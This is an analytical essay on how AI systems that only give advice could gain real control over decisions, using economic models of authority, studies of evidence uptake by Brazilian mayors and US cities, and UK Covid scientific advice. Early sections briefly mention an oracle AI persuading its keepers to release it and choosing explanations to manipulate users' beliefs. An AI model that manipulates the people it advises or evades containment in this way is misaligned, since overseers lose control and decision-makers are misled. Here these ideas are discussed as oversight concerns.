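# How AI systems that only give advice could gain power

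## What it means for an adviser to have power

Advisory AI is any AI system that provides information, forecasts, options or recommendations and leaves a person to decide whether to act on them. Examples include a route planner, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and a chatbot that drafts a minister's briefing. Such a system has no formal authority, meaning the recognised right to make a decision. The driver, the judge and the minister keep that right and may ignore the system's advice. Human advisers also lack formal authority, yet some have heavily influenced the decisions of governments and companies, while others have had little effect.

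An AI system that can only give advice can still change what happens, because people consult advisers in order to act on what they hear. Such a system looks safe because people are free to ignore its advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that a person has this freedom in any single exchange, but safety has to hold over the whole relationship. During that time, the share of advice the person follows can gradually rise without ever feeling like a loss.

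Influence is any difference that advice makes to a decision. Power is influence that someone or something can direct and that others cannot easily withdraw. A weather forecast influences what millions of people wear, but gives the forecaster almost no power over them.

### Systems that only answer questions

Several proposals for safe AI rely on people being free to ignore it. One is oracle AI, a proposed system that can only answer questions and has no means of acting itself. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined it as a way to handle a machine more intelligent than any human, whose goals its designers might have got wrong. Designers who cannot vouch for the machine's goals can at least withhold the means of pursuing them. Even so, they found considerable difficulties in controlling a system this narrow.

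In the same year Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related suggestion. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, partly for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, in a passage that also circulated as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but does not drive him anywhere. It displays information for him to use "or discard as I wish". Tool AI would do the same for a much wider range of tasks.

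*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most developed recent version of an advice-only AI, called "Scientist AI". Unlike an agent, which is trained to pursue goals, it would be trained to explain events and estimate probabilities. One component would generate theories about the data, and another would answer questions using those theories. Bengio and colleagues hold that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting. They want the system to help human scientists and support research on building smarter AI safely. They also want it to serve as a guardrail on AI agents by calculating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm. The action would go ahead only if that probability fell within limits set by people. This last use goes beyond advice, because the estimate can block an action without anyone deciding whether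 to follow it.

The standing objection to all three proposals is that the people who read the answers are part of the system. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) put it most plainly in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, noting that even with perfect containment, "the AI can affect the world through its answers". A clever enough oracle might talk its keepers into releasing it. An answer can also change the thing it describes, without any deceit. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple network to predict the profits of fictional companies whose investors and customers read the predictions. Each company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 once the public saw a forecast of 6. For the same company, a forecast of 10.5 would have come exactly true.

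Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two remedies, an oracle that answers as if nobody will ever read the answer and an oracle that can choose only from a short list of answers its designers consider safe. Both aim to remove the system's incentive or opportunity to manipulate people, but readers can still follow its answer, whether it is right or wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying for the Singularity Institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), raised a different problem. Suppose the system reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. If no human can check the reasoning, the user must take the answer on faith. Designers could require explanations that people can follow, but the system would then have to choose explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs, which is a way of acting on the user. Yudkowsky thought that nobody could soundly decide to build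 such a system without knowing exactly what is gained by passing its plans through a human, and he admitted that he had not got far in stating this precisely. Two economists had given a fairly precise answer for human organisations fifteen years earlier.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Different people often hold these two kinds of authority. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

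Their explanation depends on who knows what. A principal has the right to choose a project, and an agent investigates the options and recommends one. The projects all look alike until someone investigates them, and at least one would cause a large loss, so an uninformed principal would rather do nothing than pick at random. Both parties can investigate, which takes time and effort. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. The best project for the principal is worth *B* to her. The agent's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match.

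If the principal has done her homework successfully, she picks her own favourite and overrules the agent wherever they differ. If she has not and he has, she approves his proposal, because an expected *αB* is better than nothing and much better than a guess. If neither has learned anything, no project goes ahead. Before the cost of her own investigation, then, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

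Some invented numbers illustrate the result. Suppose the best project is worth 100 to the principal, and that she informs herself in 20% of decisions while the agent informs himself in 90%. His preferred project is also hers 80% of the time and is worthless to her otherwise. Over a hundred decisions, she chooses 20 projects on her own knowledge and approves 72 on his recommendation. In the other 8, neither of them is informed and no project goes ahead. About 14 of the projects she approves on his recommendation are worthless to her, but she still averages 77.6 per decision, compared with 20 if she never relied on him. The agent has real authority in 72 of the hundred decisions, even though she behaves sensibly, nobody misleads her, and she could reject any recommendation.

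The same reasoning shows when the principal regains control. She keeps investigating until the effort of becoming a little more certain outweighs the benefit, which is (1 − *αe*)*B*. With the numbers above, that benefit is 28. It rises to 56 if the stakes double, or to 64 if instead the two parties' interests diverge and *α* falls from 0.8 to 0.4. In either case she has reason to investigate more, and the more often she finds the answer herself, the less the agent's advice determines the decision. Long experience of an activity also reduces the agent's influence, because she then knows what she wants without asking. On this account, however, a better-informed agent gives her less reason to check, even if he does nothing to discourage it. If he always knows the answer, the benefit of checking falls to 20.

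Aghion and Tirole add two circumstances that increase an adviser's power. An overloaded principal has less attention for each decision and approves more of what reaches her. A principal in a hurry makes a cursory check or none. They remark that external members of a thesis jury who wait for the documents before taking an interest usually have to accept the thesis.

Economists have begun to apply the argument to AI. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, observes that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still give final approval. *AI as Strategist*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses a different model to reach a similar conclusion, that AI needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest.

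Aghion and Tirole's model fits AI advisers imperfectly because it assumes that the principal knows how well the agent's interests match her own (*α*) and uses that knowledge to decide when to check. A manager may learn this about a deputy over several years. But Park points out that organisations that buy commercial AI systems take on value judgements that the vendor has built in and does not disclose. A principal who cannot see *α* falling does not know when to start investigating, so the adviser may keep control when the model predicts that it would return to the principal.

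### Four pathways from advice to control

An adviser can gain control through delegation, which here means that the decision-maker adopts the advice on trust, without judging the matter afresh. A car owner who agrees to replace the brake discs because the mechanic says they need it has delegated the decision, while an owner who looks at the worn discs and agrees has not, even though the repair is the same. Niu (2026) explains in *The Chancellor Trap*, which compares AI decision support with the ministers of imperial China, that delegation spreads through offices because approving a polished draft takes less work than reconstructing the record behind it. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is real only if the person giving it can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice.

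Agenda-setting, in which the adviser shapes which problems, options and facts the decision-maker sees, works even on a decision-maker who judges afresh. For example, an estate agent with thirty flats for sale may show a buyer only three, which the buyer then inspects carefully and chooses among freely. Niu gives the example of the Tang court, where emperors sent military orders through palace eunuchs because the civil service was slower. The eunuchs began as messengers, but in time they gained the authority to decide which reports reached the throne first, and so which problems the emperor treated as urgent. They didn't need to falsify every document or win any argument about what the documents meant.

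A decision-maker depends on advice when it would be very hard to do without it. Oberman describes a driver who starts by asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone, though the destination has never changed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, finding out for oneself has become harder, because the driver skipped it each time it seemed unnecessary. Repeated delegation can become dependence in this way, but it doesn't always. A car owner who has trusted one mechanic for ten years can usually find another.

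Institutional embedding means that rules, contracts or routines come to require the advice or attach consequences to it. For example, a shop's software might propose the weekly shifts, and company policy might make that proposal the rota unless a supervisor writes down a reason for changing it. Even a supervisor who knows the staff well and thinks the proposal foolish may be too busy to write down a reason, and the proposal then stands. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, make the general point that delegation and organisational rules can give authority to a machine's outputs, even where the machine has nothing like a human understanding of its role. Unlike the other pathways, embedding does not depend on trust, so it can bind people who think the advice is wrong.

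### Telling influence from power

Three tests separate an adviser who has power from one who merely gets a hearing.

To tell whether advice changed people's decisions, we have to compare them with what people would have done without it, and sometimes there is no difference. The experiment behind *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) had 572 participants, some of whom served as the human advisers. The others decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 in real money between themselves and a malaria charity, after discussing the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, with another person or with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed what they did. This is roughly what one would expect from Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, since most people hardly need an adviser to find out how much they want to give away. The result is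 a reason not to assume that people follow advice they like, but it is weak evidence about decisions where the adviser knows more than they do.

Where no such comparison exists, an adviser's power can be measured only imperfectly by counting overrides, meaning decisions that depart from the recommendation. Aghion and Tirole suggest this count, with a correction for advisers who hold back proposals they expect to lose. Even with that correction, a low override rate could mean either that the decision-maker approves proposals without checking them or that she checks them carefully and has a good adviser. In the invented example above, the principal overrules the agent in about 4 per cent of his proposals. A principal who investigated every proposal thoroughly, and whose agent shared her preferences 96 per cent of the time, would overrule him just as often.

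The adviser, the company that built the system, or conceivably the system itself may be able to steer the advice. Park tested this indirectly with twenty management scenarios, each with two options. He compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, the stage at which a developer tunes a model towards values such as safety and honesty. After the training, the model was much less able to switch its recommendation when the circumstances gave good reason to. In separate ranking tasks, the training also changed whose interests the model put first. A firm that buys such a system can rewrite its instructions but cannot undo the training, so the vendor can influence the advice in a way the customer cannot. It is less clear whether the vendor can direct particular decisions this way, because a vendor that tunes a model for safety may not know how this affects advice about,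 say, closing a factory.

One test of an adviser's power is whether the decision-maker could stop relying on it. She may keep the right to stop long after stopping would be ruinous. Aghion and Tirole discuss arrangements in which a principal can take authority back only at some loss to herself, as when a legislature impeaches a president or a takeover removes a company's managers. The principal then intervenes only if the adviser's choice would harm her more than intervening would, and the adviser decides everything below that threshold. Oberman holds that having power means retaining the ability to make outcomes different. By that standard, the driver who may switch off the directions but would then be lost has given up some power. An adviser that passes only the test of changed decisions has influence, but it must pass all three tests to have power.

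The cases include human advisers because their record is longer than that of AI systems and researchers have measured it better. Rulers have relied on ministers since antiquity, while chatbots have been in government offices for only a few years. The comparison is limited because the agent in Aghion and Tirole's model wants something for himself, such as a better career or less work, and an AI system may want nothing. But the principal in the model loses control whenever she approves, without checking, a recommendation she would have rejected had she known more. Such a recommendation can come from an adviser's ambition, a vendor's choice in training, or a mistake.

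## Research findings offered to mayors and city governments

Policy researchers have very little power over the governments they advise. They cannot make a mayor read a study, and a mayor who reads one can ignore it without giving a reason. If good evidence still regularly changed what mayors did, an adviser could gain real authority through the quality of its advice alone, even if no rule required mayors to follow it and they did not depend on the adviser. Two large studies, one in Brazil and one in the United States, measured how often evidence has this effect.

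### Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that together covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Brazilian mayors are well suited to such a study because voters elect them directly and they control much of local policy, so a mayor who changes her mind can usually act on it. The researchers reached them through the conferences of the National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan association.

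One experiment measured whether officials wanted research findings and how the findings changed their beliefs. The 764 participants, about half of them mayors, worked alone on a tablet. They first guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Each participant had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give up some of them to learn what a real study of such a programme had found. The participant named the most tickets she would give up, and the tablet then drew a number at random. If the number was within her limit, she gave up that many tickets and saw the result. She had nothing to gain by misstating her limit, because it affected only whether she saw the result, while the draw set how many tickets she gave up. Participants offered 45 tickets on average, which Hjort and colleagues valued at about 36 dollars,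 and 99 per cent offered something.

A person who treats a study as one more piece of evidence should end up with a weighted average of her old belief and the study's result:

*new belief* = (1 − *π*) × *old belief* + *π* × *study's result*.

An official gives the study more weight (a larger *π*) if she was unsure to begin with or thinks the study is precise. On average, participants gave it a weight of about a third. An official who had expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations (twice what an extra year of high school adds in Brazil) and then saw a study that found 0.1 would typically settle near 0.3. But 28 per cent of participants reported no change in their estimates, although some of them may have changed their minds by less than the tablet could record.

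The officials were less good at telling strong evidence from weak. They gave more weight to larger studies, but much less than the difference in size justified. A Colombian study in the experiment was eleven times as large as a Jamaican one. By the usual statistical reasoning, the officials should have given it about eleven times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much.

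The other experiment tested whether evidence changed policy. A national convention in late 2016 drew 1,818 newly elected or re-elected mayors, and the researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue. A presenter explained that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, presented results from several trials, and showed a model letter. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminder letters.

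In the control group, 31.7 per cent did. Attending the session raised the rate by about 10 percentage points. Mayors who chose to attend may have already cared more about tax collection, so Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not. The difference was about 4 points, and they attributed all of it to the mayors who attended. The estimate for those mayors is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 20 points. Reassuringly, municipal tax officials, who had less reason than the mayors to please the researchers, reported nearly the same increase.

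If the mayors who attended were otherwise like the control group, about 32 of every hundred would have sent reminders anyway, and 10 did so because of the session. The other 58 heard the evidence and sent none. Reminder letters are cheap, uncontroversial and likely to bring in money, so most other policies would probably meet more resistance.

The experiment does not establish why the session persuaded some mayors. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well. Some mayors may have delegated the decision to the Harvard and Columbia researchers, but there is some sign that the evidence itself mattered. More than a year after the session, the mayors who attended gave more accurate estimates of the letters' effect, and so did their tax officials, who had probably learned of the findings from them.

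The session was also a mild case of agenda-setting, because the researchers asked 60 mayors about their concerns but then chose which policy to present. Mayors who attended were no more likely than others to start offering financial incentives for paying on time, a common alternative that the session did not promote.

### American cities

The Brazilian mayors heard about research done elsewhere, whereas *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines what governments do with evidence they have helped to produce. Between 2015 and 2019 the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that uses psychology to improve public services, ran 73 randomised trials with 30 US cities. In one trial, some people with unpaid traffic fines received the city's usual letter and others a simpler one, and the team compared how many in each group paid. Most of the other trials tested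 a letter, email or text the city had not sent before. City staff helped to design the new versions, which cost little and had already cleared any legal or political objections. From 2021 the researchers asked every department involved whether it had used the new version after the trial ended.

Twenty of the 73 trials, or 27 per cent, led to a change. Before publishing this result, DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, mostly academics and staff of "nudge units", to predict the results. Their average guess for the overall rate was quite close, at 32 per cent, but they were much worse at predicting which trials would lead to a change, as DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) show in a policy brief.

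| Share of trials whose new version the city adopted | Experts' prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New version had no effect or a negative one | 11% | 25% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 23% | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 47% | 30% |
| City had not sent this communication before | 30% | 12% |
| City already sent this communication | 41% | 67% |

The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption. Cities were almost as likely to adopt a version that had failed as one that had clearly worked. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17 per cent in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38 per cent in the third with the largest, but with so few trials this could be chance.

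Whether the city had already been sending the letter or email mattered far more. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of the 21 cases where the trial only changed the wording, but kept the letter or email in only 6 of the 52 cases where the trial introduced it. Two of the new communications that cities dropped or never resumed had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points.

DellaVigna and colleagues considered several explanations for this gap. The gap was just as wide for emails and texts, which cost almost nothing to send, so the cost of printing and posting new letters doesn't explain it. It also appeared between trials in the same city, so it can't arise only because well-run cities both send more letters and make better use of evidence. Officials hadn't simply forgotten the results either. When staff said they remembered them, they were right in 14 of 15 cases.

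The researchers favour organisational inertia as the explanation. A department that posts a notice every year has someone whose job is to send it, and changing the text is easy. A new letter needs somebody to make it part of the department's work after the trial ends. When cities failed to adopt a new communication, they sent nothing at all. The trials did not assign new and existing communications at random, so an unmeasured difference between them may explain part of the gap in adoption. But the gap stayed about as large when DellaVigna and colleagues allowed for policy area, effect size and many other features.

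Evidence did seem to matter when cities were testing changes to communications they already sent. They adopted the changes in nine of the ten trials that showed statistically significant benefits and in five of the other eleven, though such small numbers are only suggestive. The published figures also imply that cities kept one of the 23 new communications that had clearly worked.

A similar pattern may have occurred in Brazil. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session was more persuasive in municipalities that already sent a reminder letter. But that estimate is rough, and a model without this difference fits the data about as well.

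### Good advice without a routine

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a project goes ahead once the principal approves it. In the American cities, by contrast, officials had the information and often had no objection to the proposal, but nobody carried it out. The researchers estimated that the cities got about a third of the improvement they would have had by adopting every version with a positive effect. Counting how often officials overrode the advice would be misleading, because in many of these cases nobody had decided against it.

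Officials did not think better evidence would have helped much. DellaVigna and colleagues asked city staff, including some who had let a successful trial lapse, what would make them more likely to adopt trial results. The staff rated senior decision-makers making it a priority highest, ahead of technical support, money and extra staff time. Stronger evidence and reminders came last.

If an AI adviser's only advantage is that its recommendations are better, the American results suggest that cities will not adopt many of them, especially those that require an office to start doing something new. A city that ignores its own successful trial may also ignore an excellent proposal from an AI. People who expect a highly intelligent AI to take over an institution through the quality of its advice alone may be making the same mistake as the 118 forecasters, who expected the strength of the evidence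 to matter much more than it did.

An adviser that works within an existing routine, however, may not need a strong case. Cities adopted five of the eleven changes to existing communications that had shown no clear benefit. An AI system that revises letters an office already sends, as some officials' chatbots now do, has this advantage, and the office may adopt its mistakes as easily as its improvements. AI could also reduce inertia by doing the drafting and planning that a new communication requires. That might not be enough where managers have other priorities, and a system that also sent the letters would no longer be only giving advice. Neither study tested an AI adviser, but together they suggest that a system's influence will depend heavily on where an office uses it in its work, which tests of the system's accuracy or persuasiveness would not reveal.

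### Influence without a decision

Both studies looked for a particular finding that changed a particular policy. Carol Weiss, who studied how governments use social science, thought research seldom influenced policy this way. For *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), she and her colleagues asked 155 senior officials in American mental health agencies whether they consciously used research when making decisions. Only 7 per cent described a specific use. Another 50 per cent described general uses, such as keeping up with the field or getting a sense of direction, and 22 per cent said they did not use research consciously but that it probably affected their thinking.

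Weiss concluded that findings gradually enter officials' general understanding, where they mix with experience, conversation and the news until nobody can say where an idea came from. One official, for example, opposed building more institutions for children because research had indicated that they were unnecessary. Research had changed what he saw as the problem and which solutions he thought worth considering, though he was not applying any one study.

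Many of the officials also denied making decisions at all. They drew up budgets, wrote guidelines and commented on proposals, and a policy took shape from small steps in several offices. Weiss called this decision accretion. If no one makes the choice at a particular moment, a study can't settle it, and people act on what they already believe.

In her 1987 address *Evaluation for Decisions*, Weiss described how such beliefs spread. Policymakers hear of research from their staff, official commissions, newspapers, and interest groups that cite whatever supports their case. She argued that a single evaluation rarely changes the programme it examined, but that ideas from many evaluations affect the terms of policy debate. This resembles agenda-setting, although no single adviser sets the agenda.

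Experiments like those in Brazil would miss most of this influence. They need a policy chosen in advance, a date for measuring it, and a control group that has not received the information. An idea that spreads through the press reaches both groups, and if it changes both equally, the experiment shows no effect. The idea may also lead, ten years later, to a policy nobody thought to measure. Almost a third of the Brazilian control group already sent tax reminders, and the experiment cannot show how many of them got the idea indirectly from research.

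The American study found some evidence of indirect use. After 22 per cent of the trials, cities reported using similar wording elsewhere or later running trials of their own. This was no more common where the communication had existed before the trial, perhaps because a city can reuse an idea without continuing to send the original letter. DellaVigna and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory because it relies on what cities happened to mention.

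Weiss's account has the opposite weakness, because interviews cannot show what officials would have believed without the research, and officials may like to think they are well informed. Some use research mainly to win arguments. In an analysis published by the William T. Grant Foundation, when policymakers used research to shape understanding of an issue, they were trying to persuade other policymakers in 73 per cent of instances. Research can also influence officials for the worse. According to AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, which summarises an earlier article of hers, Weiss warned that mistaken generalisations spread in the same way as sound ones.

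Even if research influences officials as widely as Weiss argues, it gives individual researchers little power, because they disagree with one another and can't control which ideas spread or how officials interpret them. A single AI model that advised many offices could give the company behind it more power, because all the offices would receive the same assumptions and the company could change them. If this influence built up gradually, officials might find it as hard to trace as Weiss's interviewees found the influence of research.

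The officials Weiss studied did sometimes look for research to guide a particular choice, most likely when they faced something new, when a mistake would have serious consequences, or when they lacked the expertise to judge for themselves. An epidemic caused by an unfamiliar virus puts ministers in all three situations.

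## Scientific advice and the UK's first Covid lockdown

In early 2020, British ministers took most of their scientific advice about Covid from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the government convenes in a crisis. SAGE had no power to close schools or pubs. According to the UK government's *The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE)* (2020), its job was to give "coherent, coordinated advice" to COBR, the meetings at which ministers and officials manage emergencies. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, co-chaired it with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. They took its conclusions to ministers, who were free to accept or reject them.

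Heather Hallett, a former judge, led the public inquiry into the UK's response to Covid. Hallett (2025) found in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that SAGE gave high-quality advice under great pressure. She also found weaknesses in how officials asked for the advice and how it reached the people who had to act on it.

SAGE first met on 22 January. According to the British Medical Association's magazine, The Doctor, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair a COBR meeting until 2 March, although the government had received clear advice that the virus could infect up to 80 per cent of the population in the worst case. At that stage, the government planned to slow the virus down. By 13 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear that there were several times as many cases as previously estimated and that the plan risked overwhelming the health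 service. On 16 March the government asked people to avoid social contact, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home.

SAGE's advice seems to have affected both the delay and the lockdown. The Institute for Government, a think tank, reads Hallett's report as finding that Vallance and other scientists were wrong to advise against an early lockdown. By 23 March all four UK governments had clear advice to impose a lockdown, and they did. But nobody can observe what they would have done without SAGE, whereas Hjort and colleagues could compare two groups of Brazilian mayors. Other European governments locked down in the same month, and British ministers might have copied them whatever their own scientists said.

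### Choosing the questions and the options

Cabinet Office officials set most of SAGE's questions in the early months. Vallance told the Inquiry that the government often wanted more detail than the evidence could support. Members of the behavioural science group found some of the questions they were given vague. The modelling group, SPI-M-O, also chose much of its own work.

Nobody told the scientists clearly what the government was trying to achieve, or which measures it would refuse to consider. Hallett concluded that this made them cautious about what they modelled. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the Inquiry that his group spent less time in early March than it should have studying what a lockdown would do, because he had not known whether ministers would find such radical measures acceptable.

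Two or three weeks before the government adopted a lockdown on 23 March, the policy had therefore received little detailed analysis. Edmunds's account does not suggest that anyone tried to hide this option from ministers. The modellers were unsure what ministers would accept, and ministers who saw little analysis of a lockdown presumably had less reason to ask for more.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) shows how much control a person can gain by choosing what others decide on. In its model, one party makes a proposal, and voters either accept it or keep things as they are. The same reasoning applies to a minister with a single adviser.

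Imagine a scale of strictness that runs from 0, no restrictions at all, to 100, a complete lockdown. The minister would like 50, the present rules stand at 20, and she judges every policy by its distance from 50. The present rules are 30 points too lax for her, so she will accept anything up to 30 points too strict:

*strictest acceptable policy* = 50 + (50 − 20) = 80.

An adviser who would like 90 can therefore offer her 79 and nothing else. She understands both options and chooses freely, but ends up almost as far from what she wanted as she was before.

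The adviser's power depends on how much the minister dislikes the present rules. If their strictness were 40, she would accept nothing above 60, but if it were 5, she would accept rules as strict as 95. An adviser therefore has the most power in a crisis, when the minister would prefer almost any change to keeping the present rules.

The adviser's power also depends on being the only one to make an offer. If a second adviser proposes 50, the minister takes it, and the first adviser loses his power. This works only if the second adviser wants something different, because two advisers who both prefer 90 could each offer 79. Two departments that put the same question to the same AI model may have much the same problem without knowing it.

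In March 2020, the options that advisers analysed may have been too mild. If a minister wants a stricter policy than any her advisers have analysed, she will probably choose the strictest one they have, even though no adviser was trying to steer her towards it. An AI system that leaves out options because its users usually reject them could narrow their choices in the same way.

Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. A real minister can ask an adviser for another option, though she may not have time in an epidemic. The model also assumes that she knows she wants 50. Johnson could hardly have known how strict a policy he wanted without knowing how fast the virus was spreading and how many of those infected would die, and he relied on his advisers for both.

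### From the meeting to the minister

The advisers underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. According to the BBC, Vallance said the scientists had also been "wrong" to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer. Another doubtful assumption was "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions if the government imposed them too soon. A witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) linked the early delay to this fear. SAGE had a behavioural science group, but the Cabinet Office and Downing Street had their own behavioural teams, and Hallett found a lack of accountability for the advice on fatigue.

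Heneghan and Jefferson (2025) complain in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* that Hallett does not explore why advisers let such assumptions pass. Carl Heneghan has a stake in the argument, since he was one of the dissenting scientists Johnson consulted later in 2020. Hallett's report does contain part of an answer. Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list of members, and Vallance acknowledged a tendency to appoint experts who were already known. One modeller told the Inquiry that researchers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated SPI-M-O. People who have worked together for years may not notice an assumption they all share.

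SAGE's official written output was its minutes, which gave a single agreed view and left out minority opinions. This was deliberate, as a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had recommended giving governments "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". Only some of the minutes recorded how confident the scientists were. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who sat on SPI-M-O, thought presenting a single view left policymakers with too few options and pushed them towards one course of action.

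Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, gave a good reason for condensing the advice. A prime minister who hears several opinions will ask his chief advisers which to believe, and will end up relying on one person's judgment instead of a view that many scientists have already debated. Hallett thought the consensus approach had worked on balance, though she wants future minutes to explain the scientists' doubts. Vallance and Whitty still had a lot of discretion. They tried to convey the range of opinion when they briefed Johnson, but people outside the room depended on whatever notes someone had taken. SAGE's other members seldom learned what ministers thought of their work.

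Reaching agreement also took time. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, put the delay at two days at most. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), another modeller described a much longer delay. On 11 February, his research centre published its first estimate of the share of infected people who would die, but SPI-M-O wanted comparable estimates from several teams and did not report any until March. The two accounts may differ because Medley did not count the wait for other teams to do their own calculations.

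At least one scientist tried to bypass the process. A lawyer told a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that Neil Ferguson, an Imperial College modeller, had emailed a paper on the timing of restrictions to an adviser in Downing Street on 10 March. Ferguson was extremely keen for Johnson to see and understand it.

Johnson might not have understood it. Vallance wrote in his notes that July that the prime minister "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times", meaning the time an epidemic takes to double in size. Someone who does not grasp this cannot judge how much harm a week's delay will do. However much time he has, he can investigate very little, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, and must accept or reject the advice largely on trust.

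### The disputed cost of a week

The modeller who described the February delay estimated that the doubling time in mid-March was between 3.7 and 4.2 days. If infections double every four days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, which is why a few days in March make such a large difference in models of the epidemic.

According to the executive summary of Hallett's report, modelling had "established" that a compulsory lockdown on or just after 16 March would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The Office for Statistics Regulation objected in a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that "established" overstated how certain the result was. When the regulator checked the model's assumptions with Ferguson, whose evidence was one source of the figure, he confirmed that the model brought everything forward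 by a week, including the voluntary measures of 16 March as well as the lockdown.

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that the word was too definitive. He pointed out that the main report used more careful language, and he stood by Hallett's broader finding that locking down a week earlier would have saved many thousands of lives. The Inquiry had dropped the scientists' doubts when it shortened their findings for busy readers, a mistake much like the one critics saw in SAGE's minutes.

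The correction also affects how much blame ministers deserve. In the model, the voluntary measures start on about 9 March, four days before it was clear how far the virus had spread. Ministers who followed SAGE's advice exactly would probably not have acted so soon, so saving all of those 23,000 people would also have required different advice from the scientists.

Some critics reject the estimate altogether. Writing in UnHerd (2025), the economist David Paton cited a large review of studies in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3 per cent on average, and another study in which countries that acted earlier did not have fewer excess deaths. He also cited the statistician Simon Wood, who found that infections in England were already falling before each of the three national lockdowns.

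An average across many countries is weak evidence about a single week of rapid growth in one of them, and countries that acted early differed from the rest in other ways. Wood's finding is a more serious challenge. If infections were falling before 23 March, the voluntary measures probably caused much of the decline, and compulsion added less than Hallett supposed. But in the model the voluntary measures also began earlier, so acting a week earlier could have saved many people even if the lockdown itself was unnecessary.

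Paton also complained that Hallett never weighed the harm that lockdowns did against their benefits. Ministers could not do so in 2020. SAGE's remit left out economics, the government set up no equivalent body for it, and the Treasury did not think it could meaningfully model the overall cost of a lockdown. According to *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), it is unclear whether the restrictions saved lives on balance, since large economic shocks also shorten people's lives. This claim remains contentious, but ministers had detailed projections of deaths from the virus and no comparable analysis of the harm the restrictions would do.

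### "Following the science"

Ministers told the public that they were "following the science", using some version of the phrase at 15 of the 30 press conferences the UK government held between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Anyone who believed them would have thought that ministers had delegated the decisions to SAGE. But Johnson told the Inquiry that a conversation with Whitty on 28 February had already convinced him that many of the choices were moral and political ones that only elected politicians could make.

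Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, thought that ministers had used the phrase as a "shield" when decisions were unpopular. Hallett agreed that it obscured ministers' responsibility, and suggested that it might have contributed to the abuse of scientists. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park, and he needed police protection for nine months. Advisers can evidently be blamed for decisions they have little control over.

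Vallance's rule was that "science advisers advise and ministers decide", and Hallett wants governments to make that distinction much clearer. Scholars of scientific advice doubt that anyone can draw the line that clearly. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the committees that advise American regulators, Sheila Jasanoff argued that advisers and officials negotiate where science stops and policy starts, and that calling a judgement scientific helps to protect it from challenge. SPI-M-O's choice of what to model rested partly on a guess about politics, although it looked technical.

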